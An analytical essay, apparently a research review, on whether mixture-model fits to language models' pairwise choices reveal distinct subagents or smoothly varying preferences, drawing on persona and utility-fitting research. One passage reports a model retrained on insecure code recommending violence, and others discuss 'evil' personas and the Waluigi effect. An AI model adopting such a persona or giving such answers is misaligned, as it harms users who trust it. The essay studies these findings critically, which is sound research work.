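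The one-class fits are a problem for the explanation because a single Bradley–Terry class, with or without coin flips, always satisfies strong transitivity. The one-class fit for Gemma 4 31B on half-lives therefore leaves that model's violations unexplained. Chawla and colleagues say intransitive choices could also come from comparisons along several dimensions or from noise that is correlated between items.

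The largest counts are also hard to interpret. The model allows at most five classes, so a value of 4.89 means that all five have similar shares, and a higher limit might have given a higher count. Chawla and colleagues report that, on simulated data, the method recovers up to four classes well but does worse with five. The appendix lists simulations with one, two, three and five classes, so it isn't clear what the claim about four rests on. The correlation between true and estimated scores fell from 1.00 with one class to 0.95 with five, where most of the error was in the smaller classes. Recovery failed when coin flips dominated the answers, or when there were many classes with similar scores.

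All the simulated data came from the mixture, so these tests show that the method can find classes that exist, but not how many it would report for a model whose weights vary continuously. In the previous section, weights spread evenly over a triangle gave the same choice probabilities for three items as a mixture of three orderings in which two thirds of choices are coin flips. Chawla and colleagues' mixture also includes coin flips, so it could fit data from that triangle with three classes.

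### Moral classes and classes about Denver

Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas and found three classes:

- The first accounts for 59% of the comparisons. It spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals.
- The second, with 26%, does roughly the opposite, sparing doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women.
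- The third, with 15%, has no clear description and is unrelated to the ranking of Gemma 4 31B, the model whose single class resembles the first human class (with a rank correlation of 0.68).

These percentages are shares of comparisons, not people. The model draws a class separately for each comparison, regardless of who answered, so the 26% could come from a minority of respondents or from about a quarter of everyone's answers. For humans, records of who gave which answers could show which.

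Gemma 3 12B's classes are harder to describe. One spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B come from the same family, but their overall rankings correlate at only 0.06.

Several models also have more than one class on the factual tasks, where no values are involved. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third among the 50 cities in two classes, with shares of 29% and 12%, and 41st in its largest class. Among the groups of three cities that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all groups. Qwen 2.5 14B has a similar problem with Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and reserve the term value pluralism for the jokes and the moral dilemmas. The fit can't distinguish confusion from pluralism, and they base the distinction on the subject of the questions.

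If only Denver's position is unstable, a model may have one ranking in which Denver's score varies a lot from answer to answer and the other scores vary little, rather than several complete rankings. Win rates could help distinguish these two descriptions. If Denver ranks third in 41% of answers and 41st in the rest, it should beat nearly every city ranked between those positions about 41% of the time. If its score varies smoothly around a single value, its win rate should rise steadily as the opposing city gets smaller.

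### Predicting pairs that the fit has not seen

The best evidence for the mixture comes from a test on held-out data. Chawla and colleagues split the pairs of items into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted the win rates in the fifth. The mixture matched or beat the single Bradley–Terry model, with and without coin flips, in most combinations of language model and task. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives tasks.

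This makes it unlikely that the classes on those two tasks are just overfitting. It also makes it unlikely that they come only from the letters, because the letters for a held-out pair are unrelated to those for other pairs.

The gains were small or absent on jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the fits on those tasks are close to one class, but their table shows more than one class for five of the seven models on jokes and for four on cities, with a count of 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B. A high count therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions.

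The test compares the mixture only with Bradley–Terry models. A fairer comparison would also include a continuous distribution of scores and a single ordering that replaces the logit formula with a flexible curve, like the one in the transitivity test. Hess and van Cranenburgh fitted both discrete and continuous mixtures to data on trips and vaccines, and which was better depended on the likelihood. Imai and colleagues fitted a continuous distribution to human judgements of language models' answers, but not to a model's own choices.

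Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate several classes from noise that is correlated between items. They also say nothing outside the fit has confirmed the components, and they suggest looking for them in the models' reasoning or internal activity. A footnote limits the claim to *as if* behavior, but the conclusion describes language models as containing multiple latent orderings and as a "parliament of thoughts".

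### Where would the draw of a class happen?

When a language model answers with a single letter, it computes a score for every possible next piece of text and turns the scores into probabilities with the logit formula. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that such a choice is exactly a logit, in which the scores are the utilities and the random sampling of the output is the noise. The size of the noise depends on a setting called temperature. The probabilities are fixed given the prompt, so there is no step at which the model could draw one of several classes.

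Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers, but its fit has 4.48 classes on half-lives. For a given pair of items, only the version of the question and the random sampling vary between its answers. The classes must therefore summarize differences between versions, or differences in how the model scores an item depending on the item it is compared with. They can't be different states that the model enters at random when it sees the same prompt.

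A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it chooses, and that reasoning can differ between attempts. One attempt at a moral dilemma might focus on age and another on social status. This could work something like drawing a latent class for each attempt, and Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for classes there. But varied reasoning does not always lead to varied choices. Foster asked models to play a simple game in which one player's prize for a certain option was raised. After reasoning, Gemma 4 31B made the same choice in all 40 attempts for 65 of the 72 versions of the question with the higher prize.

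When that game gave Gemma 4 31B no reason to favor either option, the model chose the one listed first in all 1,440 answers. Each option came first equally often, so each option's pooled share was 50%. Foster warns that such a share doesn't show that the model randomizes.

Pooling can create classes in the same way. Suppose a model has one ranking, A, B, C. When two items are neighbors in the ranking it can't decide and picks the first one listed, but it always picks A over C. Averaging over both orders gives

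$$P(A,B) = \tfrac12, \qquad P(B,C) = \tfrac12, \qquad P(A,C) = 1$$

A single Bradley–Terry model can't fit these probabilities, because the first two imply equal scores for all three items, which would make the third 1/2. Two equally large classes fit them exactly, one with the ranking B, A, C and the other with A, C, B, but neither is the language model's actual ranking. The transitivity test wouldn't detect the problem, since the probabilities satisfy the strong form of transitivity.

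Chawla and colleagues fit their mixture to each pair's total wins across all eight versions, with no term for order. They say that a more flexible model could absorb effects like prompt order. It isn't known how much leaving out order affects their results. Gemma 4 31B, the model with the extreme order effect in Foster's game, has only one class on three of the four tasks. A simple check would be to fit the mixture within each version, as Chawla and colleagues did for the transitivity test.

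Buchanan and Foster found almost perfectly transitive choices in twelve language models. They asked about investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which are probably easier to trade off than the people in a moral dilemma. The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a third investment that was strictly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two over the other. A mixture of tastes, a common explanation for such failures in human data, can't explain them here because each answer is a single logit given its prompt. Adding an option changes the prompt, and the scores of the original options change with it.

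### One utility function per model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted one utility function to each of 23 language models. They used 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, in both orders. In their model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each outcome $x$ has a normally distributed utility with its own mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$. The draws for different outcomes are independent, so the gap between two utilities is also normal. If $s_{xy}$ is the standard deviation of that gap, the model predicts

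$$P(x,y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{s_{xy}}\right), \qquad s_{xy}^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. The probability of finding a cycle among three outcomes also fell with model size, to below 1% for the largest. Linear functions of a model's internal activity predicted the mean and variance of each outcome's utility, and for larger models they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. No comparable check exists for the classes that Chawla and colleagues found.

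Chawla and colleagues treat their transitivity test as rejecting the Thurstonian model. But that model gives each outcome its own variance, so its noise isn't identically distributed. Suppose A, B and C have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. Then A beats B 57% of the time and B beats C almost always, but A beats C only 63% of the time, which breaks strong transitivity. So a single ranking with unequal noise can produce the kind of violation that the test measures, but not a majority cycle like the one involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman. It would be useful to count such cycles and compare the Thurstonian model with the mixture on the same data.

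High accuracy doesn't rule out several orderings either. Mazeika and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it matches the majority choice. If a model follows one ranking in 70% of its answers and the reverse in the other 30%, the first ranking predicts the majority choice for every pair. Its accuracy is then 100%, although it mispredicts 30% of the answers.

Mazeika and colleagues calculate from fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If its choices came from several preference orderings, that ratio could be a blend of them that few individual answers follow.

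Later studies have reused the method. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) compared 144 scenarios in all 10,296 possible pairs, with ten answers per pair, and also scored accuracy by the majority choice. With ten answers, the standard error of a 50% win rate is about 16 percentage points, so a single pair provides little evidence about whether the probabilities fit one ranking.

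In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven language models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and policies. In the first three, the outcomes were lives saved. Accuracy on held-out choices averaged 0.944 across the 28 fits, and the lowest was 0.889.

They then tested whether the utilities also affected the quality of the models' writing. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models, which didn't see the outcome, judged the texts in pairs. Texts written for an outcome the writing model ranked high beat texts written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). A direct instruction to try hard raised the win rate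 to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better writing.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices in a survey shouldn't count as evidence that the preferences inferred from them motivate the model elsewhere. The same caution applies to the classes in a mixture, which are also inferred from survey answers.

### Weights that move with the prompt

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to choose hotel rooms for a user. Each model chose 240 times between two rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. Reusens and colleagues fitted a plain logit to each model's answers. They considered a mixed logit "not conceptually warranted" because each set of answers came from one model with fixed parameters and a fixed prompt, not from a population of people with different tastes.

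This is reasonable for one prompt, especially since they set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from the output. The noise in their logit then represents whatever the utility function misses about the rooms. But when they changed the prompt, the weights changed a lot. The table shows how much each model would pay for access to the hotel club, in Hong Kong dollars per night. For comparison, the guests in an earlier study of people would pay 437. (The figures for three past choices follow from the increases that Reusens and colleagues report.)

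| What the prompt says about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| A student on a tight budget | −190 | 160 | no estimate |
| Three past choices, all of the dearer room | about 12,000 | about 11,500 | about 8,500 |
| A business traveler whose company pays | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 |

There is no estimate for Gemini with the student because it always chose the cheaper room, and the other two models did so in over 95% of cases. The value of a feature is its weight divided by the weight on price, so the very large values for the business traveler don't necessarily mean that Gemini puts a large weight on the club. Its values for all six features rose by factors between 26 and 131, as they would if its weight on price shrank almost to zero.

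Smaller changes to the prompt also affected the estimates. Removing the description of the club's services reduced Llama's value for club access from $1,874 to $864. Swapping the order of the rooms reduced its value for a harbour view from $511 to $193.

If a researcher pooled the answers for the student and the business traveler without recording which was which, a latent class model with two classes would probably fit much better than a plain logit, and the classes would correspond to the two prompts. If the researcher instead gave the same language model prompts for a hundred users whose budgets rose in small steps, the weights might vary smoothly, and a continuous mixture could fit better. The shape of the mixing distribution would therefore depend on which prompts the researcher chose.

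## Is a good mixture fit evidence of distinct subagents?

A good mixture fit is weak evidence of distinct subagents. It supports them only to the extent that a model with smoothly varying preference weights would fit the same choices worse, and the two models often fit about equally well. Failing to find a mixture isn't strong evidence against subagents either, because several subagents that make each choice jointly can behave exactly like a single logit chooser. Better evidence would come from testing what the subagent claim implies beyond the mixture model. Research on language models' personas (the characters they adopt) is relevant to some of these tests, and so far some findings support the subagent claim while others count against it.

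### What the claim adds

A latent class model assumes only that the observed choice probabilities are an average of a few logits. To call the classes subagents is to make three further claims. First, each class has a stable utility function, so a class that prefers A to B today also does so tomorrow and under another wording. Second, the weights in a class's utility function appear together. If one class puts a large weight on people's age and none on their status, a prompt that makes the system weigh age heavily should also make it ignore status. Third, a subagent should affect more than one kind of choice. One that spares children in car dilemmas should favor a children's hospital when the system divides a budget.

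Chawla and colleagues fitted each task separately and let the mixture model draw a new class for every comparison, so they could have obtained the same fits even if the AI had no distinct subagents.

### How much a good fit should count

Bayes' rule says how far the choices should shift our odds between subagents and smoothly varying weights:

$$\frac{P(\text{subagents} \mid \text{choices})}{P(\text{smooth} \mid \text{choices})} = \frac{P(\text{subagents})}{P(\text{smooth})} \times \frac{P(\text{choices} \mid \text{subagents})}{P(\text{choices} \mid \text{smooth})}$$

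The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Comparing classes with a single logit doesn't tell us what it is, because a single logit is neither of the two hypotheses. In the smartphone data on trips, for example, three classes beat fixed weights by 684 log-likelihood points, which looks overwhelming until one sees that a continuous mixture beat them by 986. In Train's car survey, nine classes and two normals had equally many parameters and log-likelihoods only 0.5 apart. That gives a ratio of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, in favor of the classes. (These are ratios of best fits. A full calculation would average the likelihood over all the parameter values that each hypothesis allows.)

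Suppose a latent class model would fit well with probability 0.95 if the AI had distinct subagents, and with probability 0.9 if its preference weights varied smoothly. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, so a good fit alone would raise a prior probability of 20% for subagents to only 21%.

A third possibility is that the choices do fall into classes but the classes aren't subagents. They might come from different wordings of the question, or from different mistakes about the size of Denver. A latent class model gives the choices the same likelihood in either case, so its fit can't show whether the classes are subagents.

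### Dictators and committees

Subagents could share control in at least two ways. In the first, the system picks one at random to make each choice. The system's choice probabilities are then a weighted average of the subagents' probabilities, as in a latent class model. Statisticians call this a linear pool, and *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) compares it to a random dictatorship.

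In the second, all the subagents influence every choice, and the system multiplies their probabilities together, each raised to a power $a_k$ that measures the subagent's influence. The powers add up to 1. This is a logarithmic pool. If each subagent is a logit chooser with probabilities $P_k(i)$, utilities $u_k(i)$ and denominator $Z_k$, then

$$\prod_k P_k(i)^{a_k} = \frac{e^{\sum_k a_k u_k(i)}}{\prod_k Z_k^{a_k}}$$

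$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\bar u(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\bar u(j)}}, \qquad \bar u(i) = \sum_k a_k u_k(i)$$

The denominator in the first line is the same for every option, so it cancels when we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The result is a single logit in which each option's utility is the average of the subagents' utilities for that option.

Two equally influential subagents might choose among three options, A, B and C. If the first has utilities of 4, 3 and 0 for them and the second has 0, 3 and 4, the averages are 2, 3 and 2.

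| Who chooses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent alone | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| Second subagent alone | 1.3% | 26.5% | 72.1% |
| One of them at random (linear pool) | 36.7% | 26.5% | 36.7% |
| Both together (logarithmic pool) | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |

The logarithmic pool favors B, the compromise, which neither subagent alone would choose most often. Under the linear pool, removing C from the menu lowers the ratio of A choices to B choices from 1.38 to 0.64, so independence of irrelevant alternatives fails, as it does in other mixtures. Under the logarithmic pool, the ratio is 0.37 with or without C. A researcher who fitted a mixture to the logarithmic pool's choices would find one class, and the choices would pass every test of transitivity, even though two subagents with opposed interests made them.

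More data of the same kind wouldn't help identify the subagents, because the logarithmic pool is a single logit on every menu. Average utilities of 2, 3 and 2 could also come from two subagents, one with utilities of 12, 3 and −8 and the other with −8, 3 and 12, or from a single chooser with no subagents.

The result is different if the subagents' influence varies across prompts. Suppose the first subagent has 90% of the influence on some prompts, 80% on others, and so on. The averaged utilities then fall at different points on the line between (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4), and a researcher who pooled the answers would find a continuous mixed logit. So two distinct subagents can produce continuous preference heterogeneity.

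### When subagents gain by joining

Lee and colleagues build a theory of composite agents on logarithmic pooling. In their framework, an agent is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, and it counts an outcome as good to the degree that it gives the outcome a high probability. Its welfare from outcome $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$. They choose this measure because developers train language models to maximize the log-probability of the training text. An agent $P_i$ benefits from joining a group with pooled distribution $P$ if its welfare gap is positive:

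$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i] - \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

In the example above, both subagents have a gap of about −1.1, because each gives up its favorite option in the compromise. If the utility of B rises from 3 to 6 for both, each picks B 88% of the time alone, and the logarithmic pool picks it 96% of the time. Both gaps are then positive, at about 0.11, because the subagents agree on the best option and pooling suppresses the two they disagree about.

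Lee and colleagues prove that such gains for everyone are possible with any number of agents if there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, two agents with different probabilities can't both gain. Under linear pooling, if one member of a group gains, another loses. In the revised example, drawing a dictator at random gives both subagents a gap of −0.23. Some sets of agents contain a loser however much influence each has. When a composite agent gains by joining a larger group, its parts may still lose.

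The most important result for interpreting a mixture fit is Lee and colleagues' proof that any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct subagents. All but one of the subagents can be chosen freely. As long as the last one has some influence, we can solve for the log-probabilities it needs for the pool to match the original distribution, because any finite log-probabilities can be rescaled into a valid distribution. By a second theorem, we can even fix some subagents in advance and find others that complete the set. So in principle, any language model can be described as containing a subagent with any tastes at all.

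They then apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, the observation that training a model to be helpful can make the opposite character easier to elicit. Suppose a friendly component, Luigi, gains influence while the model's overall behavior stays close to what it was. By the theorem, if no other friendly component loses influence, a component pulling the opposite way must gain some. They also prove that, at least for small changes, bringing out the hostile component and then suppressing it lowers the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone.

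Lee and colleagues caution that their components needn't match any circuit or persona inside a trained model, and that names like Luigi are heuristic. Their agents also don't meet the definition of subagents used here, because the theory describes one step of text at a time and doesn't require a component to persist from one step to the next.

A language model's architecture doesn't settle whether its pooling is linear or logarithmic. Lee and colleagues point out that whenever parts of a network add their contributions to the final scores, the output is a logarithmic pool. But those scores can equal the logarithm of an average, so a network can also produce a linear pool. Prediction favors linear pooling. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first stage of training as learning to simulate the many characters that appear in text. If the model is uncertain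 which kind of author wrote a passage, its best forecast of the next word is the average of the forecasts for each kind, weighted by how likely each kind is. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) represents a model's answers as such an average over "latent concepts".

### Fitting a smooth rival

The most direct way to estimate the likelihood ratio is to fit a continuous distribution to the same answers, along with the mixture of normals that contains both forms. All the models should let the same weights vary. If the classes predict held-out answers clearly better than the continuous distribution does, and the estimated spread within each class is close to zero, the weights are probably discrete. But the same result could appear if the continuous distribution has the wrong shape, such as a symmetric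 one for skewed weights, or if the data pool answers to several wordings.

If the continuous model fits better, that is evidence against subagents that take turns with sharply different priorities, but not against a committee whose members' influence varies, since such a committee also has smoothly varying weights.

### Looking for a gap between conversations

A researcher could also estimate the weights in each conversation separately, from many choices, and plot the estimates. If one of two subagents made all the choices in each conversation, the estimates would form two clumps with a gap between them, whereas smooth variation in the weights would fill the gap.

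Estimation error also fills the gap between classes in the distribution of estimated weights. If the true weight is near 1 and the options differ by one unit of the attribute, a weight estimated from 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.5. Two equally large classes then show up as two humps only if their weights are more than about 1 apart. With 80 answers, the standard error falls to 0.25, and classes 0.5 apart begin to show as two humps.

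Estimates from a fitted latent class model can't be used for this, because with many answers per conversation the model assigns each conversation to one class with near certainty. The estimates would therefore cluster at each class's weights even if the true weights varied continuously. The researcher's prompts can also create a gap, for example if the only hotel guests in them are the student and the business traveler.

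### Following a class into another kind of choice

If the classes are subagents, a conversation should stay in the same class throughout, and its class should predict choices in an area that wasn't used to fit the model. One could test this by classifying each conversation by the AI's answers to moral dilemmas, then predicting how the AI divides a budget in the same conversation. Failure would be strong evidence against subagents, unless nothing they disagree about matters in both areas. But success wouldn't establish that the classes are discrete, because a single weight that varies smoothly across conversations, such as concern for children, would also carry over from the dilemmas to the budget.

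Comparing conversations within the same class makes this test more informative. If the classes are real, differences between these conversations in one area are due to chance and don't help predict their choices in the other. If the weights vary smoothly, the differences do help. Suppose each conversation answers 20 questions in the first area and chooses A with the same probability $p$ in both areas. The table compares a $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 with two equally sized classes at $p$ = 0.21 and $p$ = 0.79.

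| A's among the first 20 answers | Forecast of A in the second area, smooth | Forecast, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 55% | 75% |
| 19 | 91% | 79% |

If there are classes, both conversations probably belong to the second. The smooth forecasts for them differ by 36 points and the class forecasts by 4. With more classes, the two columns differ less, so the test is most useful when a study claims only two or three classes.

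Choices can persist within a conversation even if the conversation didn't start in a class. A perfect predictor of text by two equally common kinds of author, who choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, would give A as its first answer half of the time. Once the text contains an A, the next answer is A with probability 0.82, as for a person of unknown type in the earlier example. A system that draws one kind of author at the start and keeps it would have the same probabilities, but the predictor's conversation doesn't belong to either class before the first answer. Repeated answers in one conversation therefore can't show that the class came before the answers. If copies of the opening each answer one question, every copy will choose A with the same 50% probability.

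The best evidence that dispositions carry over between areas comes from retraining. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave misaligned answers, such as recommendations of violence, to half of their evaluation questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. Training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports also produced closely similar internal changes. Marks and colleagues explain that the model is inferring a character, since someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is probably malicious in other ways. They note that training on the same code no longer has the broad effect when the prompt openly asks for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request is little evidence about the character.

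This looks like several dispositions moving as a unit, as the subagent claim requires. But it shows only what a model can become after retraining, not that its ordinary answers alternate between such units. Zhou and Ackerman found almost no carry-over in ordinary models, where utilities from one set of choices hardly affected the quality of writing.

### Changing the prompt by degrees

Suppose a researcher changes a prompt in small steps from one persona towards another. Bigelow and colleagues' experiments show why it is too simple to expect the AI's choices to change abruptly if it has subagents and gradually if it has smooth weights.

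They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, whether it would say various statements, such as ones that a psychopath would agree with. Before each question, they showed it up to 128 earlier questions with answers in character. They also added a steering vector to the model's internal activity, that is, a fixed push in the direction that separates the persona from its opposite. For five personas, a simple formula predicted how often the model would answer in character:

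$$\ln\frac{P(\text{in character})}{1 - P(\text{in character})} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the push, $N$ is the number of examples, and $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are estimated from the data. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

The right-hand side changes smoothly, but the probability follows an S-curve, so a modest change in the prompt near the middle can flip the behavior. Moving the log odds from −3 to 3 takes the probability from 5% to 95%. A jump in choices is poor evidence of separate subagents unless the log odds jump too. The formula assumes only two concepts, the persona and its opposite, and Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages rather than single answers. In some other models, steering had no clear effect.

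We can learn more from several questions than from one. If the prompt changes only the shares of two fixed classes, the choice probability on each question moves linearly from its value in one class to its value in the other, and at each step every question has moved the same fraction of the way. If the prompt instead gradually shifts the preference weights, the log odds move linearly and the fractions differ between questions.

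| | Start | End | Halfway, shares change | Halfway, weights slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 73% |
| Question 2 | 88% | 2% | 45% | 27% |

No single share could produce the last column, since the first question implies a 29% share for the new class and the second implies 71%. Bigelow and colleagues' formula equates the probability of answering in character with the persona's share, so it can't distinguish the two columns. This test separates subagents that take turns from everything else. A committee whose members gradually gain or lose influence would slide, just like a single utility function with changing weights.

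*PersonaManifold* (2026) examines the middle more directly by moving a model's internal activity between a conflict-averse pediatrician and a combative trial lawyer. At 30% of the way along a straight line, the reply to a colleague's public criticism began to push back, broke off and turned conciliatory again. This could be two characters taking turns within a reply. It could equally result from pushing the activity into a region it rarely reaches, since this pair is among those least suited to a straight path. The reply is also a single selected example.

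Some preferences clearly can change without the rest of a model's character changing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) added sentences like "you adore cheese" to the prompt and measured both the model's choices of tasks and an internal measure of how much it favored each one. On the tasks related to the added sentence, changes in the two had a correlation of about 0.95. A researcher who mixed such prompts could produce a separate "class" for each food.

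### Looking for matching internal states

If a fitted class is a subagent, something inside the network should differ when that subagent is producing the choices. To test this, a researcher first predicts the class from internal activity before the answer appears, in conversations that weren't used in the fit. The researcher then changes that activity and checks whether the choices shift towards the class's whole ranking, including items and tasks that weren't used to identify the activity. Successful prediction alone would not show that the class is a subagent, because internal activity has thousands of dimensions and also encodes the prompt's wording, which might be all that the classes reflect. Chawla and colleagues have not run this test on their classes.

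Work on personas shows what such states might look like. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three open-weight models to play 275 roles, such as analyst, bard and ghost, and averaged the internal activity for each role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70% of the differences between roles. The main dimension runs from fantastical characters to evaluators and consultants, with the default assistant almost at the evaluator end. In ordinary conversations, though, these dimensions covered only 19% to 34% of the variation in activity.

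Having few dimensions doesn't decide between classes and smooth variation, because four dimensions can hold either five tight clusters or a continuous cloud. Models seem to move through this space gradually. In conversations with an emotionally distressed user, or about the model's own nature, the activity drifted away from the assistant's end over many turns. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers models towards a particular region but "only loosely tethers them to it".

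Beckmann and Butlin propose that the space contains stable regions, which a model tends to enter and is then hard to move out of. They see partial evidence for three: the assistant, an "evil" persona, and a persona called Aura that claims to be conscious. The evil persona is the strongest candidate for a subagent other than the assistant, because quite different kinds of narrow training lead to it and it is hard to steer a conversation away from it. They note that it takes pressure from the conversation to move a model out of the assistant region, but that would also be true if there were a smooth range of characters with one strong default.

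A small experiment also tested how a persona persists. It used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had become Aura, and altered only the stored internal records of the model's earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original records and a language model every time with the altered ones. So a persona can persist through internal states as well as through the text of the conversation. In a second experiment, the persona's position was active only while the model wrote its own replies, not while it read the user's messages.

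Other findings fit less well with the idea of stable regions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) let models talk to themselves and found that each model's conversations ended in its own region, distinct from those of other models, with some variation by topic and role. That suggests one region per model rather than several. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that as descriptions of personas became more detailed, the internal activity for different personas became more alike, so prompting with a hundred detailed personas may produce far fewer than a hundred distinct states. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that "persona" has no precise definition yet, and treats a persona as a disposition encoded by a direction in the activity. Activity can vary by degree along a direction, so methods that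 look for directions will tend to find smooth variation.

The study by Gilg and colleagues is the closest to the question of separate utility functions. They fitted utilities to the choices that Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B made between thousands of tasks, then found a direction in the models' internal activity that predicted these utilities on new tasks, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.94. They trained the direction only on the default assistant, but it also predicted the choices of prompted personas, including an evil one. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but the direction still predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. Pushing Gemma along this direction made all the personas choose the favored task about 95% of the time, up from about 5%.

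This suggests that prompted personas partly share one mechanism for evaluating tasks, and that the persona changes what counts as good for that mechanism. The result fits one system with adjustable weights somewhat better than several subagents with separate mechanisms. But 0.24 is a weak correlation, and when the researchers compared the default Qwen with a version retrained to be a sadist, the direction learned from one was essentially uninformative about the other. Steering with the learned direction didn't work on Qwen either. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may keep personas more separate.

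### The best case each way

The best argument for reading classes as subagents starts with how language models are trained. Chawla and colleagues argue that training on text by millions of authors, and then on feedback from many raters, leaves a population of perspectives in the model. The evil persona shows that a bundle of dispositions can recur across unrelated tasks, and the experiment on stored replies shows that a persona can last. It would therefore not be surprising if several rankings lay behind a model's moral choices. Chawla and colleagues also report that models whose overall rankings disagree can still share a component, which would be unlikely if the components were just noise. But models trained on similar text could also share a continuous range of preference weights, which would make their fitted classes resemble one another.

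There are also reasons to doubt that the classes are subagents. The mixture fits have not been compared with a smooth distribution of preferences, and classes also appear in answers about city populations, where a subagent's own values would make no difference. Most of the evidence from inside the models concerns directions along which they can move by degrees. The evil persona looks most like a subagent, but it appears after retraining or long, carefully built conversations, while the mixtures come from isolated questions about jokes, cities and accidents. Even if the evil persona is a subagent, that would be little evidence that the second class in a model's joke preferences is one.
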